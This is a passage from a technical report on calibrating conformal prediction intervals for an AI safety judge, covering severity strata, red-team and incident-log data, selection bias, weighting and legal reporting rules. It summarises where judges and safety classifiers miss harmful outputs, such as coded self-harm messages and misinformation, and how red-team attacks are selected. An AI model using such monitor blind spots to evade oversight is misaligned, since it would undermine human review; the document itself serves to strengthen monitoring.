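A developer can choose the strata using a sample set aside for that purpose. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) groups patients by whether a particular measurement is missing from their records, and chooses the measurement using data from hospitals that contributed nothing to training or calibration. Because the grouping is fixed before anyone sees the calibration outcomes, the usual guarantee holds in each group without any correction for the choice, as long as the group's calibration and test records are exchangeable.

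### A severe stratum that gets worse

Coverage within a stratum still holds when the mix of strata changes, but it can fail when the mix of grades within the stratum changes, if the judge's errors depend on the grade. Suppose 40 of the 50 severe calibration outputs have grades 7 or 8, and the intervals cover 95% of such outputs. The other ten have grades 9 or 10, and the intervals cover 70% of outputs with those grades. Overall coverage in the stratum is then 90%. If four in five later severe outputs have grades 9 or 10, coverage falls to 75%.

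Starting a new stratum at 9 would protect against this change, and ten outputs are just enough for a finite 90% threshold. But grade 10 has no upper limit on harm. If the outputs graded 10 become worse than any the panel has seen, they will still be graded 10, so splitting the strata further by grade cannot separate them from the old ones.

Whether the guarantee still holds then depends on the judge. Coverage may rise because more extreme harm is easier to recognise and the judge makes smaller errors, or it may fall because the harm involves technical knowledge that the judge lacks. The calibration data cannot show which will happen.

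### A new model version

If a new version of the model produces the same kinds of severe output but less often, the old thresholds remain valid. However, safety training may remove some kinds more effectively than others.

In the recording example, the correct threshold of 5 gives 90% coverage of the 1,000 severe outputs, so the intervals miss 100. If the new version prevents 80% of the severe outputs with scores up to 4 but none of the others, 360 severe outputs remain, and the intervals still miss the same 100. The new model is much safer, but coverage has fallen from 90% to 72%. A developer who expected 90% coverage would expect only 36 misses.

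Calibrating strata separately does not prevent this. The hospital study's bound on coverage error includes one term for differences between groups and another for changes within a group between the calibration and test sites. Separate calibration removes only the first. If the developer can bound how far the scores within a stratum have shifted, they can also bound the loss of coverage. Otherwise they need severe outputs from the new version.

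Replacing the judge is easier because the developer can run the new judge on the old calibration outputs and recompute the thresholds without new grades from the panel. The guarantee holds as long as the new judge was not trained on those outputs.

### Reading intervals only for flagged outputs

People also select which new outputs to look at, so selection affects more than the calibration set. Stratum coverage still ensures that the developer flags at least 90% of severe outputs on average, because the guarantee applies to all severe outputs. But the intervals for flagged outputs may contain the panel's grade less than 90% of the time.

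With separate thresholds, the developer in the running example flagged 1,600 of 10,000 outputs, including 1,140 minor ones. The judge graded many of these minor outputs too high, which is also a common reason for an interval to miss. The target allows 950 misses among all 9,500 minor outputs. If 600 of those misses are among the 1,140 flagged minor outputs, coverage for that group is 47%.

For severe outputs, flagging has the opposite effect. The interval of an unflagged severe output contains no severe grade, so it always misses the true grade. If the intervals cover 45 of 50 severe outputs and the developer flags 47 of them, coverage is 96% (45/47) among the flagged severe outputs, compared with 90% among all severe outputs.

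The shortfall matters when someone acts on the intervals, for instance by blocking every output whose interval contains only severe grades. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery analysis in which the prediction sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active" were wrong.

Jin and Ren give a method for selection-conditional coverage, which is coverage among the cases that someone selects:

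P(Y ∈ C(X) | the new output is selected) ≥ 1 − α.

The method calibrates only on outputs that remain comparable with the new one after selection. To find them, it swaps the new output with each calibration output and applies the selection rule again. If the rule would also select the calibration output in the new one's place, the method adds that output to the reference set. It then sets the threshold at the usual quantile, computed from the reference set alone. If the selection rule depends on the calibration grades, the method has to build the reference set separately for different candidate grades.

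Suppose experts read the 120 outputs that the judge grades highest among 10,000 new ones, and the highest grade among the rest is 5.1. Any calibration output that the judge grades above 5.1 would also have made the top 120 if it had replaced one of the selected outputs, so the reference set consists of those calibration outputs. If there are 120 of them, the 90% threshold is their 109th smallest score.

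The guarantee requires the new output to be exchangeable with the calibration outputs, given the features of the other new outputs. The selection rule must also not depend on the order of the calibration data. If there are no ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most the average of 1/(1 + the size of the reference set).

Jin and Ren tested the method on hospital records by predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care. They used 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing, and repeated the random split 500 times. In one test, they selected patients whose standard conformal interval ended below six days. This is similar to a developer leaving outputs unread when their intervals contain only low grades. At high coverage targets, the standard intervals covered too few of the selected patients, while the new method's coverage matched the target.

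The direction of the error is hard to predict. In another test, on drug compounds, the standard prediction sets covered too few of the compounds with the highest predicted activity under one nonconformity score and too many under another.

Selection-conditional coverage is an average over all selected outputs, so the dilution bound also applies to it. The 120 calibration outputs in the reference set include 10 severe ones. Because 11 scores may lie above the threshold, the intervals could miss all 10 severe outputs.

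The developer can combine the two guarantees by testing severe candidate grades only against severe outputs in the reference set. Given both the stratum and the selection, those outputs are still exchangeable with a new selected severe output. But only 10 of the original 50 severe outputs remain, so the 90% threshold is the largest of their scores.

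## Calibrating on red-team data

Red-teamers look for severe outputs, so they find them much faster than a panel that grades ordinary traffic. This makes red-team data an obvious source of calibration outputs for the severe stratum. Whether the resulting threshold works in deployment depends on how the testers found and recorded those outputs.

### How testers select the data

Testers select cases in at least four ways, and each changes the probability that a case is recorded. Coverage within each stratum still holds if the proportions of the strata change, but coverage in the severe stratum can fall if the kinds of cases within it change.

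| Step | Effect on the recording probability | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for failures | Higher for requests that testers expect to work, zero for kinds nobody thinks of | The mix and the severe cases |
| Building on what worked | Higher for variants of earlier successes | The severe cases, which also stop being independent |
| Stopping at the first success | Lower for further outputs from the same request | The severe cases |
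| Keeping only successes | Zero for outputs that fail the criterion of success | Only the mix if the panel's grade is the criterion, otherwise the severe cases too |

Automated testers also build on what worked. In one test in *GPT-Red* (2026), an automated red-teamer worked through ten data-theft scenarios, applying lessons from earlier attempts and choosing which scenario to attack next.

If testers stop at the first success on each request, their data won't reflect how common each kind of severe output is in actual use. Suppose users make one dangerous request 99 times as often as another, and both are equally likely to produce a severe output. The testers record one severe output for each, so the rarer request accounts for half of the recorded outputs instead of 1%.

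Keeping only successful attacks is not always a problem for calibration. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of harmful reasoning by language models, keeps 1,565 harmful and 452 partially harmful traces and leaves out the safe ones. If the labels are right, this changes the proportions of the strata but not the distribution within each one.

Filtering the prompts is riskier. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), WildJailbreak, a large set of adversarial prompts, was built by having language models rewrite harmful requests using tactics collected from real users, and then removing low-risk and off-topic prompts. But *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that attackers can also obtain harmful information through harmless-looking requests. If the filter removes such requests, the severe outputs they lead to have a recording probability of zero.

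### The criterion of success

Testers often let an automated evaluator decide what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the evaluator decide.

They then ran two attacks on two open-weight Llama models, using 520 harmful requests, and applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same outputs. One author labelled the 1,040 responses to the first attack by hand and marked 48 as successes. The table shows how four of the evaluators compared with these labels.

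| Evaluator | Labelled successes missed, of 48 | Other responses counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

The success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across the eight evaluators. The evaluators disagreed on 112 responses, including 39 of the 48 labelled successes. At most nine of the 48 would therefore enter a dataset under all eight evaluators.

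The HarmBench classifier disproportionately missed misinformation, such as fake news. It missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were misinformation. A calibration set selected by the classifier would therefore contain too little misinformation. If prediction intervals covered 90% of the 27 successes the classifier accepts but none of the 21 it rejects, they would cover only about 51% of all 48.

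The risk is greatest when the developer is calibrating intervals for the same judge that serves as the evaluator, because the calibration set then lacks that judge's worst errors.

Even with the same evaluator, the success rate depends on the cut-off. Wan and colleagues found a rate of 4.6% when they counted grades of 3 or more on one judge's five-point scale, and 1.3% when they counted only the top grade, as some of the papers do.

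The counts of missed successes are rough because they depend on one person's yes-or-no labels, which do not affect the disagreement between evaluators.

### How red-team prompts differ from ordinary traffic

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of red-team prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a word-based measure, the average similarity was 0.18 within the red-team sets and 0.057 between them and the real queries. A measure based on a neural network gave almost the same figures. Real queries cover so many topics that they may also have little in common with one another, which probably explains part of the gap.

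Red-team sets also differ from one another. By other measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. WildJailbreak prompts average about 142 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 18 in HarmBench. A threshold calibrated on one set may therefore fail on another.

Real attackers' prompts might resemble the red-team sets more than ordinary queries do. Kaur did not measure this and knows of no large public collection of such prompts.

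*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares published tests of Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support, with its real use. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. On two of four published test sets, Ash and six general-purpose models all responded appropriately nearly every time, so these sets would supply almost no failures for calibration.

They also audited 20,000 real conversations, in which users often expressed risk indirectly. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in that code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag the messages. Testers who write prompts from a list of known risks are unlikely to come up with such a case.

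### Weighted conformal prediction

If the calibration data over-represent some kinds of output, the developer can give those outputs less weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to do this without losing the coverage guarantee. Their method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the grade given the input stays the same.

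Let P(x) be the probability (or density) of features x in the calibration data, and Q(x) the same for new outputs. The weight is the likelihood ratio

w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

For example, suppose agent actions make up 10% of the calibration outputs and 30% of the new ones, and the two sets otherwise match. Each agent action then has a weight of 30/10, or 3, and every other output has a weight of 70/90, or about 0.78.

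The threshold is a weighted quantile of the scores:

1. Compute the weights of the n calibration outputs and of the new output.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all n + 1, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Assign the new output's share to a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown.
4. Starting from the smallest score, add up the shares until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.

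With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The proof is similar. Suppose we know the n + 1 outputs but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one, while under covariate shift, each has a probability equal to its share of the total weight. So with probability at least 1 − α, the new score is among the lowest scores whose weights make up 1 − α of the total.

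Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Average coverage fell to 82.2% without weights but was 90.8% with the true weights.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues did this by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant factor that cancels when the weights are divided by their total. Average coverage with estimated weights was 91.0%, but this was an easy case, with only five features and a shift that one of the two classifiers they tried could represent exactly. Even in this case, the other classifier sometimes gave a probability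 of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99.

Errors in the weights can lower coverage. If the developer estimates the weights from separate data, the guarantee holds for the distribution of outputs that those weights imply. Coverage on the true distribution can fall below the guaranteed level by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outputs. For example, suppose the weights imply that 20% of new outputs are agent actions, but the true share is 30% and everything else is right. A 90% target then guarantees coverage of at least 80%.

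In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study systems that must answer a minimum share of new queries while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit. They prove that if a developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data can make up for not knowing their exact values. Of 1,024 simulated settings, their method could certify both requirements in 583 with exact weights, but in only 8 with weights estimated under a model fixed in advance.

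### Weights within the severe stratum

To protect severe outputs, the developer applies the weighted method to the severe calibration outputs alone and uses the resulting threshold only for severe candidate grades. The weight should then compare severe outputs in deployment with severe outputs in the red-team data. If the probability that an output with features x is severe is the same in both, Bayes' rule gives

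Q(x | S)/P(x | S) = [Q(x)/P(x)] × [P(S)/Q(S)].

The last factor is the same for every output, so it cancels. The developer can therefore estimate the weights from ungraded outputs, which are plentiful.

This requires a record of the testers' failed attempts, because P(x) describes everything they tried. If only the successes were kept, comparing them with all deployment traffic gives too little weight to the kinds of output that are most often severe.

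For the guarantee to hold in the severe stratum, four assumptions must be true:

- The calibration outputs are independent draws from one distribution, and the new output is independent of them.
- Among severe outputs with the same features, scores have the same distribution in both sets.
- Every kind of severe output that occurs in deployment could also have appeared in the red-team data.
- The developer knows the weights.

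The second assumption is plausible if the features include the whole conversation, since the judge and the panel grade what they read. But hardly any conversations appear in both sets, so the developer must estimate the weights from a few features, such as topic and length. The assumption then has to hold given only those features. It could fail if testers who rework a chemistry request many times get more detailed instructions than users who ask once, even when the topic and length are the same.

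Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general result in which the weight may also depend on the grade. This would cover the case where testers report grade 9 outputs more readily than grade 7 outputs, but the developer would have to know how much more readily.

Weighting cannot correct for kinds of prompts that testers never tried, because the calibration set contains no scores for them. If such prompts cause 20% of the severe outputs in deployment, 90% coverage of the others guarantees only 72% coverage overall. The classifier may give a very large weight to a new output that is unlike anything in the red-team data, in which case the output's interval includes every severe grade and a person reads the output. But if the features do not capture what is new about the output, it gets an ordinary weight and a threshold that may be too low.

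### A worked example

Suppose 40 of the 50 severe calibration outputs came from elaborate prompts, which testers use far more than ordinary users do, and each has a weight of 0.1. The other 10 came from plain requests and have a weight of 2 each. The 10 outputs from plain requests account for 20 of the total weight of 24.

A common formula for the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted outputs that would be as informative, is

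(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 24²/40.4 ≈ 14.

Tibshirani and colleagues found that the formula worked well in their experiment, where coverage varied about as much with weighted calibration as with unweighted calibration on a random subset of the effective size. With 14 severe outputs instead of 50, the standard deviation of coverage at a 90% target rises from about 4 percentage points to about 8.

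Which targets are possible depends on the new output's weight.

| New output | Share assigned to infinity | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a plain request (weight 2) | 2/26 = 7.7% | Can be finite | Includes every severe grade |
| From an elaborate prompt (weight 0.1) | 0.1/24.1 = 0.4% | Can be finite | Can be finite |

For a new plain request, the calibration scores hold only 92.3% of the total weight, so they cannot reach 95%. They can reach 90%, but only if the outputs above the threshold have a combined weight of at most 0.6. Each of the 10 plain requests weighs more than that, so the threshold must be at least as high as the largest score in that group.

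### When testers learn from earlier results

When testers base each prompt on what worked before, the calibration outputs are no longer independent draws from one distribution. Kaur argues that a hundred attempts by an expert, each based on the last, count as only one trial.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) solved a simpler version of this problem in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. A protein engineer measures an independent random sample of proteins, trains a model on the results and uses it to choose a new protein. The new protein depends on the earlier measurements, but the relationship between a protein and its properties stays the same. The researchers call this feedback covariate shift.

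Their method also weights the scores, but the weights depend on the data. To weight an earlier protein, it swaps that protein with the new one and computes how likely the engineer's procedure would have been to choose the earlier one. This likelihood depends on the new protein's unknown measurement, so the method repeats the calculation for every candidate value. Coverage is then at least 1 − α for any prediction model.

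The engineer can calculate these probabilities because the selection rule is a known formula, but nobody can write one down for a human tester. For an automated red-teamer, a developer could in principle estimate the probabilities by rerunning it many times with altered histories, though this would take a lot of compute.

Red-teaming usually has many rounds, and each can depend on all earlier ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to this case. Suppose we know which outputs occurred but not their order. The share of output i is the total probability of all orders in which it comes last, divided by the total probability of all orders.

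For example, suppose we have one calibration output and one new output, and one of them came from a plain request and the other from an elaborate version of it. If the order "plain, then elaborate" has a probability density of 0.03 and the reverse has 0.01, the elaborate output is the new one with probability 0.03/0.04, or 75%. Under exchangeability, it would be 50%.

This works for any joint distribution with a density, but the developer has to know that density. With 50 calibration outputs and a new one, there are also 51! orders to consider, or about 10^66. Prinster and colleagues derive faster versions for cases where an algorithm chooses the inputs by a known rule. In simulated protein design and active learning, where a model picks its own training examples, these versions kept their coverage when earlier methods did not.

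Splitting the data is more practical. Fannjiang and colleagues show that the problem becomes ordinary covariate shift if one part of the data guides the choice of new inputs and a separate part is used only for calibration. A red team could use its first campaigns to develop prompts, settle on one way of generating them, and then draw a fresh batch for calibration without adapting to the results. The fresh outputs are independent given the earlier campaigns, but they still need weights to represent deployment.

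### Grading a random sample instead

A random sample of deployment traffic gives every output the same chance of being recorded, so the developer needs no weights. It also includes kinds of severe output that testers never thought of, but a sample with 50 severe outputs has a 61% chance of missing a kind that makes up 1% of severe outputs.

The drawback of random sampling is the grading time. At five minutes per output, one person needs 833 hours to grade the 10,000 outputs in the running example. But the 50 weighted red-team outputs are only as informative as about 14 randomly sampled severe outputs, and finding those 14 takes about 2,900 gradings, or 240 hours. Even if the weights are exactly right, using the red-team data saves at most that much grading.

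Random sampling becomes impractical for rarer failures. In the Ash study, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. Zero failures in 600 conversations gives a 95% upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, but leaves no failures to calibrate on. A larger audit of 20,000 conversations found three failures, though clinicians reviewed only those conversations that a judge had flagged and the safety classifier had missed. At that rate, finding 50 failures by random sampling would take about 330,000 conversations.

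A sample also represents only the period it comes from. Jones and colleagues make the same point about forecasting rare behaviours from beta-test data.

The developer can reduce the number of panel gradings by sampling suspicious outputs more heavily, with probabilities chosen in advance. Suppose the panel grades every output that the judge grades 2.5 or higher and a random 5% of the rest. In 50,000 outputs with the mix of the running example, the panel would grade about 10,100. It would find about 235 severe outputs among the suspicious ones and, on average, 0.75 of the 15 severe outputs among the rest.

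The weights are 1 for suspicious outputs and 20 for the others, and they are exact because the developer chose the sampling probabilities. If the panel finds one severe output among the others, the effective sample size is about 102, compared with 50 for a simple random sample that costs nearly the same. But for new outputs that the judge grades below 2.5, the 90% threshold is at least that one output's score.

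## Calibrating on incident logs

When failures are very rare, a random sample contains too few severe outputs to calibrate on. An incident log could supply more, because it collects harms from everyone who uses a system. These harms also arose in real use rather than being provoked by red-teamers. But a harm enters a log only if someone notices and reports it, which may be less likely when the judge rated the output harmless.

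### How a harm reaches a public database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages that a harm has to pass. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Stage | What has to happen | A harm that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | A user slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | A loan applicant never learns that a model scored the application |
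| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | A user deletes the conversation |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A company settles a complaint privately |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a local newspaper covers the story |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The report describes a general pattern, not an event |

The probability that an output is recorded is the product of its chances of passing each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones, so small differences at each stage compound. If one kind of severe output has an 80% chance of passing each of six stages and another has a 40% chance, the first is recorded 26% of the time and the second 0.4%, a ratio of 64.

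Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people most often, and slow or diffuse harms least often. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children. A journalist, litigant, regulator or platform described every incident, and none of the records contains a child's own account.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count*, collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents.

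### Two public databases

Volunteers submit news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The database contained 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in data from May 2024.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news stories. It had listed 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 hazards that could have led to incidents. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so news coverage of a trial or an anniversary can create a new entry for an old incident. A developer who calibrated on these entries could count the same output several times.

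Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how much the databases leave out. They focused on cases where US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. From OpenAI's published rates and data on chatbot use, they estimated 2.4 million such failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database contained two individual cases from 2024 and six from 2025. The OECD monitor had one from 2024 and three from 2025 after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

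A failure therefore had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being recorded. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, but even if the true number of failures were 100 times smaller, the databases would contain only about one in 10,000 of them. All four individual cases in the OECD monitor involved suicide or self-harm, so they provide little evidence about severe replies that left no visible injury.

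Incident counts are also a poor guide to whether a system is getting safer. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, including general articles and safety tests, rose from 2 to 12. But the estimated number of conversations about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, and the share in which the chatbot failed fell from 60% to 33%.

### What calibration needs from a log

The developer needs the output, the panel's grade and the judge's grade to compute a nonconformity score. Public databases often supply none of these. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) report in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these databases usually omit sensitive details such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Agarwal and Nene found it difficult even to determine how severe an incident was from the records in two databases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has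 487 records of failures by AI agents, but none shows which tools the agent could use, and too few sources report the financial loss or whether the action was reversible.

The AI Incident Database asks developers and deployers to add their own accounts of incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents had received an official response since the database began asking.

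Even a log that includes the outputs may lack three other things:

- **The prediction made beforehand.** The developer can run the judge on a saved output later, but if a newer judge trained on reports of the incident, the developer has to leave that output out, as with any other training example.
- **Harmless outputs.** Without them, the developer cannot set thresholds for the other strata or estimate how many harmless outputs people would have to read.
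- **A count of uses.** Fifty severe outputs could come from 10,000 uses or from a billion. The developer needs the total to estimate how many severe outputs will go unflagged.

A developer's internal logs can contain all of this. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators. Outputs in internal logs also skip the disclosure and capture stages, because the developer already has them.

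If staff examine only conversations that the judge flagged or users complained about, the incident log will still omit severe outputs that neither the judge nor users identified as harmful.

Selection can also make the threshold too high. If the developer uses the judge to block dangerous outputs, the harms that still occur are mostly those the judge failed to recognise, so a log of these harms contains too many large errors. Coverage is then higher than promised, but people have to read more outputs than necessary.

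### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws could make incident data less dependent on news coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, recommends mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the US rules for cyber incidents. Three laws matter most for general-purpose AI.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Status in December 2026 |
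|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incidents | High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

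Under the EU's AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, delaying the high-risk obligations by 16 months for listed uses, such as hiring, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). Few reports about high-risk systems are therefore likely before December 2027. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the obligations for general-purpose models were not delayed. The Act does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive.

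California's definition is narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Mayer Brown (2025) adds that they exclude information a model provides if it is already publicly available in a similar form.

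A report under SB 53 would not be enough for calibration, because it need not include the model's output. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. From 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025), the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information.

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The amended law is close to California's, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* highlights its shorter reporting deadline.

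### Reporting thresholds and severity strata

Cases below a reporting threshold have zero probability of being recorded. The threshold therefore removes the lower part of any stratum that extends below it, but does not affect a stratum that lies entirely above it.

Suppose the severe stratum starts at grade 7, but staff log only outputs with grades 9 and 10. Calibrating on this log supports 90% coverage for those two grades only. Coverage of the whole stratum will be lower if the judge is worse at recognising grades 7 and 8.

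Thresholds also change. In July 2025, the California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) still gave SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risks as more than 100 deaths. Halving that threshold brings in smaller disasters, which may have different causes and look different to a judge.

In a second invented example, a model produces 80 outputs with grade 7 or 8 and 20 with grade 9 or 10 every year. Staff log only grades 9 and 10 in the first year, and everything from grade 7 up in the second. The combined log has 80 outputs with grade 7 or 8 and 40 with grade 9 or 10, so the higher grades make up a third of the log but only a fifth of the model's outputs from grade 7 up. The developer can avoid this distortion by starting a new stratum at grade 9, the old threshold. The stratum for grades 9 and 10 then uses data from both years, and the one for grades 7 and 8 uses only the second year's.

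Legal thresholds create a further difficulty because they depend on consequences. Two users may receive the same dangerous reply, which a panel would grade the same in both cases, but only one user may act on it. The recorded scores still have the right distribution if harm depends on luck unrelated to the judge's error, but not if people noticed the more obviously dangerous replies in time to prevent harm.

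Finally, a finite 90% threshold requires at least nine cases. Nobody should wait for nine disasters that each kill more than 50 people.

### A bound for unknown selection

Weighting could correct for selection if the developer knew the recording probabilities, but these are unknown for incident logs. A guarantee is still possible under the weaker assumption that the recording probabilities of any two outputs in the severe stratum differ by at most a factor G.

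Take a fixed threshold, and let m be the share of severe outputs that the intervals miss. Let r_miss be the average recording probability of the missed outputs and r_hit that of the covered ones. The odds of a miss are the share of misses divided by the share of hits, so

recorded odds = (m × r_miss) / ((1 − m) × r_hit) = true odds × r_miss / r_hit.

Since r_hit is at most G times r_miss,

true odds ≤ G × recorded odds.

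With α = 0.1, the recorded odds of a miss are 1/9. If G is 5, the true odds can be as high as 5/9, so the intervals could miss up to 5 in 14 severe outputs, or 36%.

To keep the true miss rate at α, the developer has to calibrate at a stricter level β, chosen so that G times its odds equal the odds of α:

β = α / (α + G(1 − α)).

For α = 0.1 and G = 5, this is 0.1/4.6, or 1/46. With 50 severe outputs, the rank is ⌈51 × 45/46⌉ = 50, so the threshold is the largest score. The table gives the figures for other values of G at a 90% target.

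| G | Highest miss rate if the developer ignores selection | Stricter level β | Severe outputs needed for a finite threshold | Rank with 50 severe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1/10 | 9 | 46 |
| 2 | 18% | 1/19 | 18 | 49 |
| 5 | 36% | 1/46 | 45 | 50 |
| 10 | 53% | 1/91 | 90 | None |

Allowing for selection means people have to read many outputs. With G = 2, they have to read about 6,200 of every 10,000, the same as in the earlier example where the 49th smallest score was 6. With G = 5, they would have to read at least as many.

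The argument so far covers a fixed threshold, but conformal prediction controls the miss rate averaged over calibration sets. If the recorded miss rate is x, the true miss rate is at most Gx/(1 + (G − 1)x). This bound is concave in x, so its average over calibration sets is no higher than its value at the average x. Calibrating at β keeps the average x at or below β, which keeps the average true miss rate at or below α.

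Calibrating on incident logs works only if the recorded outputs are independent draws from one distribution and the new output is independent of them. The logs often violate this assumption. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that a single product can generate many incidents, and one widely reported case can lead journalists to look for others like it.

The bound is cautious because it allows for the worst pattern of selection. In the earlier example of 1,000 severe outputs, recording probabilities ranged from 1% to 8%, so G was 8. The intervals missed 5 of the 60 recorded outputs, which gives odds of 1/11. Multiplying by G gives an upper bound of 8/11 on the true odds, or a miss rate of 42%. The true miss rate was lower, at 20%, because covered outputs were on average 2.75 times as likely to be recorded as missed ones, not 8 times.

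The same reasoning gives a lower bound, since the true odds of a miss are at least the recorded odds divided by G. If the intervals missed half of a large number of recorded severe outputs and G is 5, they miss at least 1 in 6 of all severe outputs. An incident log can therefore be good evidence that intervals are failing, even when it is too selective to show that they work.

### The published methods behind the bound

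Statisticians first developed this approach for medicine and education. They wanted to predict how a person would fare under a treatment, when some unmeasured factor had influenced who received it. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, assume that each case's true weight lies between a known lower and upper limit. They give the lowest weights to the scores up to a candidate threshold and the highest weights to the larger scores and the new case. With limits of 1 and G, the threshold is the score at the lowest rank k for which

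k / (k + G(n + 1 − k)) ≥ 1 − α.

With 50 severe outputs and G = 5, rank 49 gives 49/59, or 83%, and rank 50 gives 50/55, or 91%. The method therefore also selects the largest score. *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) introduced an equivalent procedure at about the same time.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 500 to 5,000 calibration cases and selection close to the worst their assumption allowed. Across 1,000 runs per setting, average coverage met the target at every strength of selection they tried, up to a factor of 5. Coverage fell below the target for intervals that ignored the selection. Their factor limits the odds of selection instead of its probability, but odds and probability are almost the same when recording is rare.

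They also report, for each person, how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion. A developer could do the same for each unflagged output to see which decisions depend on an optimistic view of the log. With 50 severe outputs, the 49th score becomes the threshold once G exceeds about 1.8. If that score is 6 and the 48th is lower, an output that the judge grades 1 goes unflagged when G is below about 1.8 and needs review when G is higher.

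Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) train predictors under a related assumption in *Learning from a Biased Sample*. Observed features may affect selection by any amount, but among cases with the same features, each case's probability of selection must lie between 1/Γ and Γ times their average. The probabilities for two such cases can therefore differ by a factor of up to Γ², so G = 5 corresponds to Γ of about 2.2. Separating the effect of observed features from other selection effects is also useful for incident logs. If a developer knows how much more often users report chat replies than agent actions, the developer can use weights to correct for that difference, and G only has to cover the differences that remain.

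### How to justify a value of G

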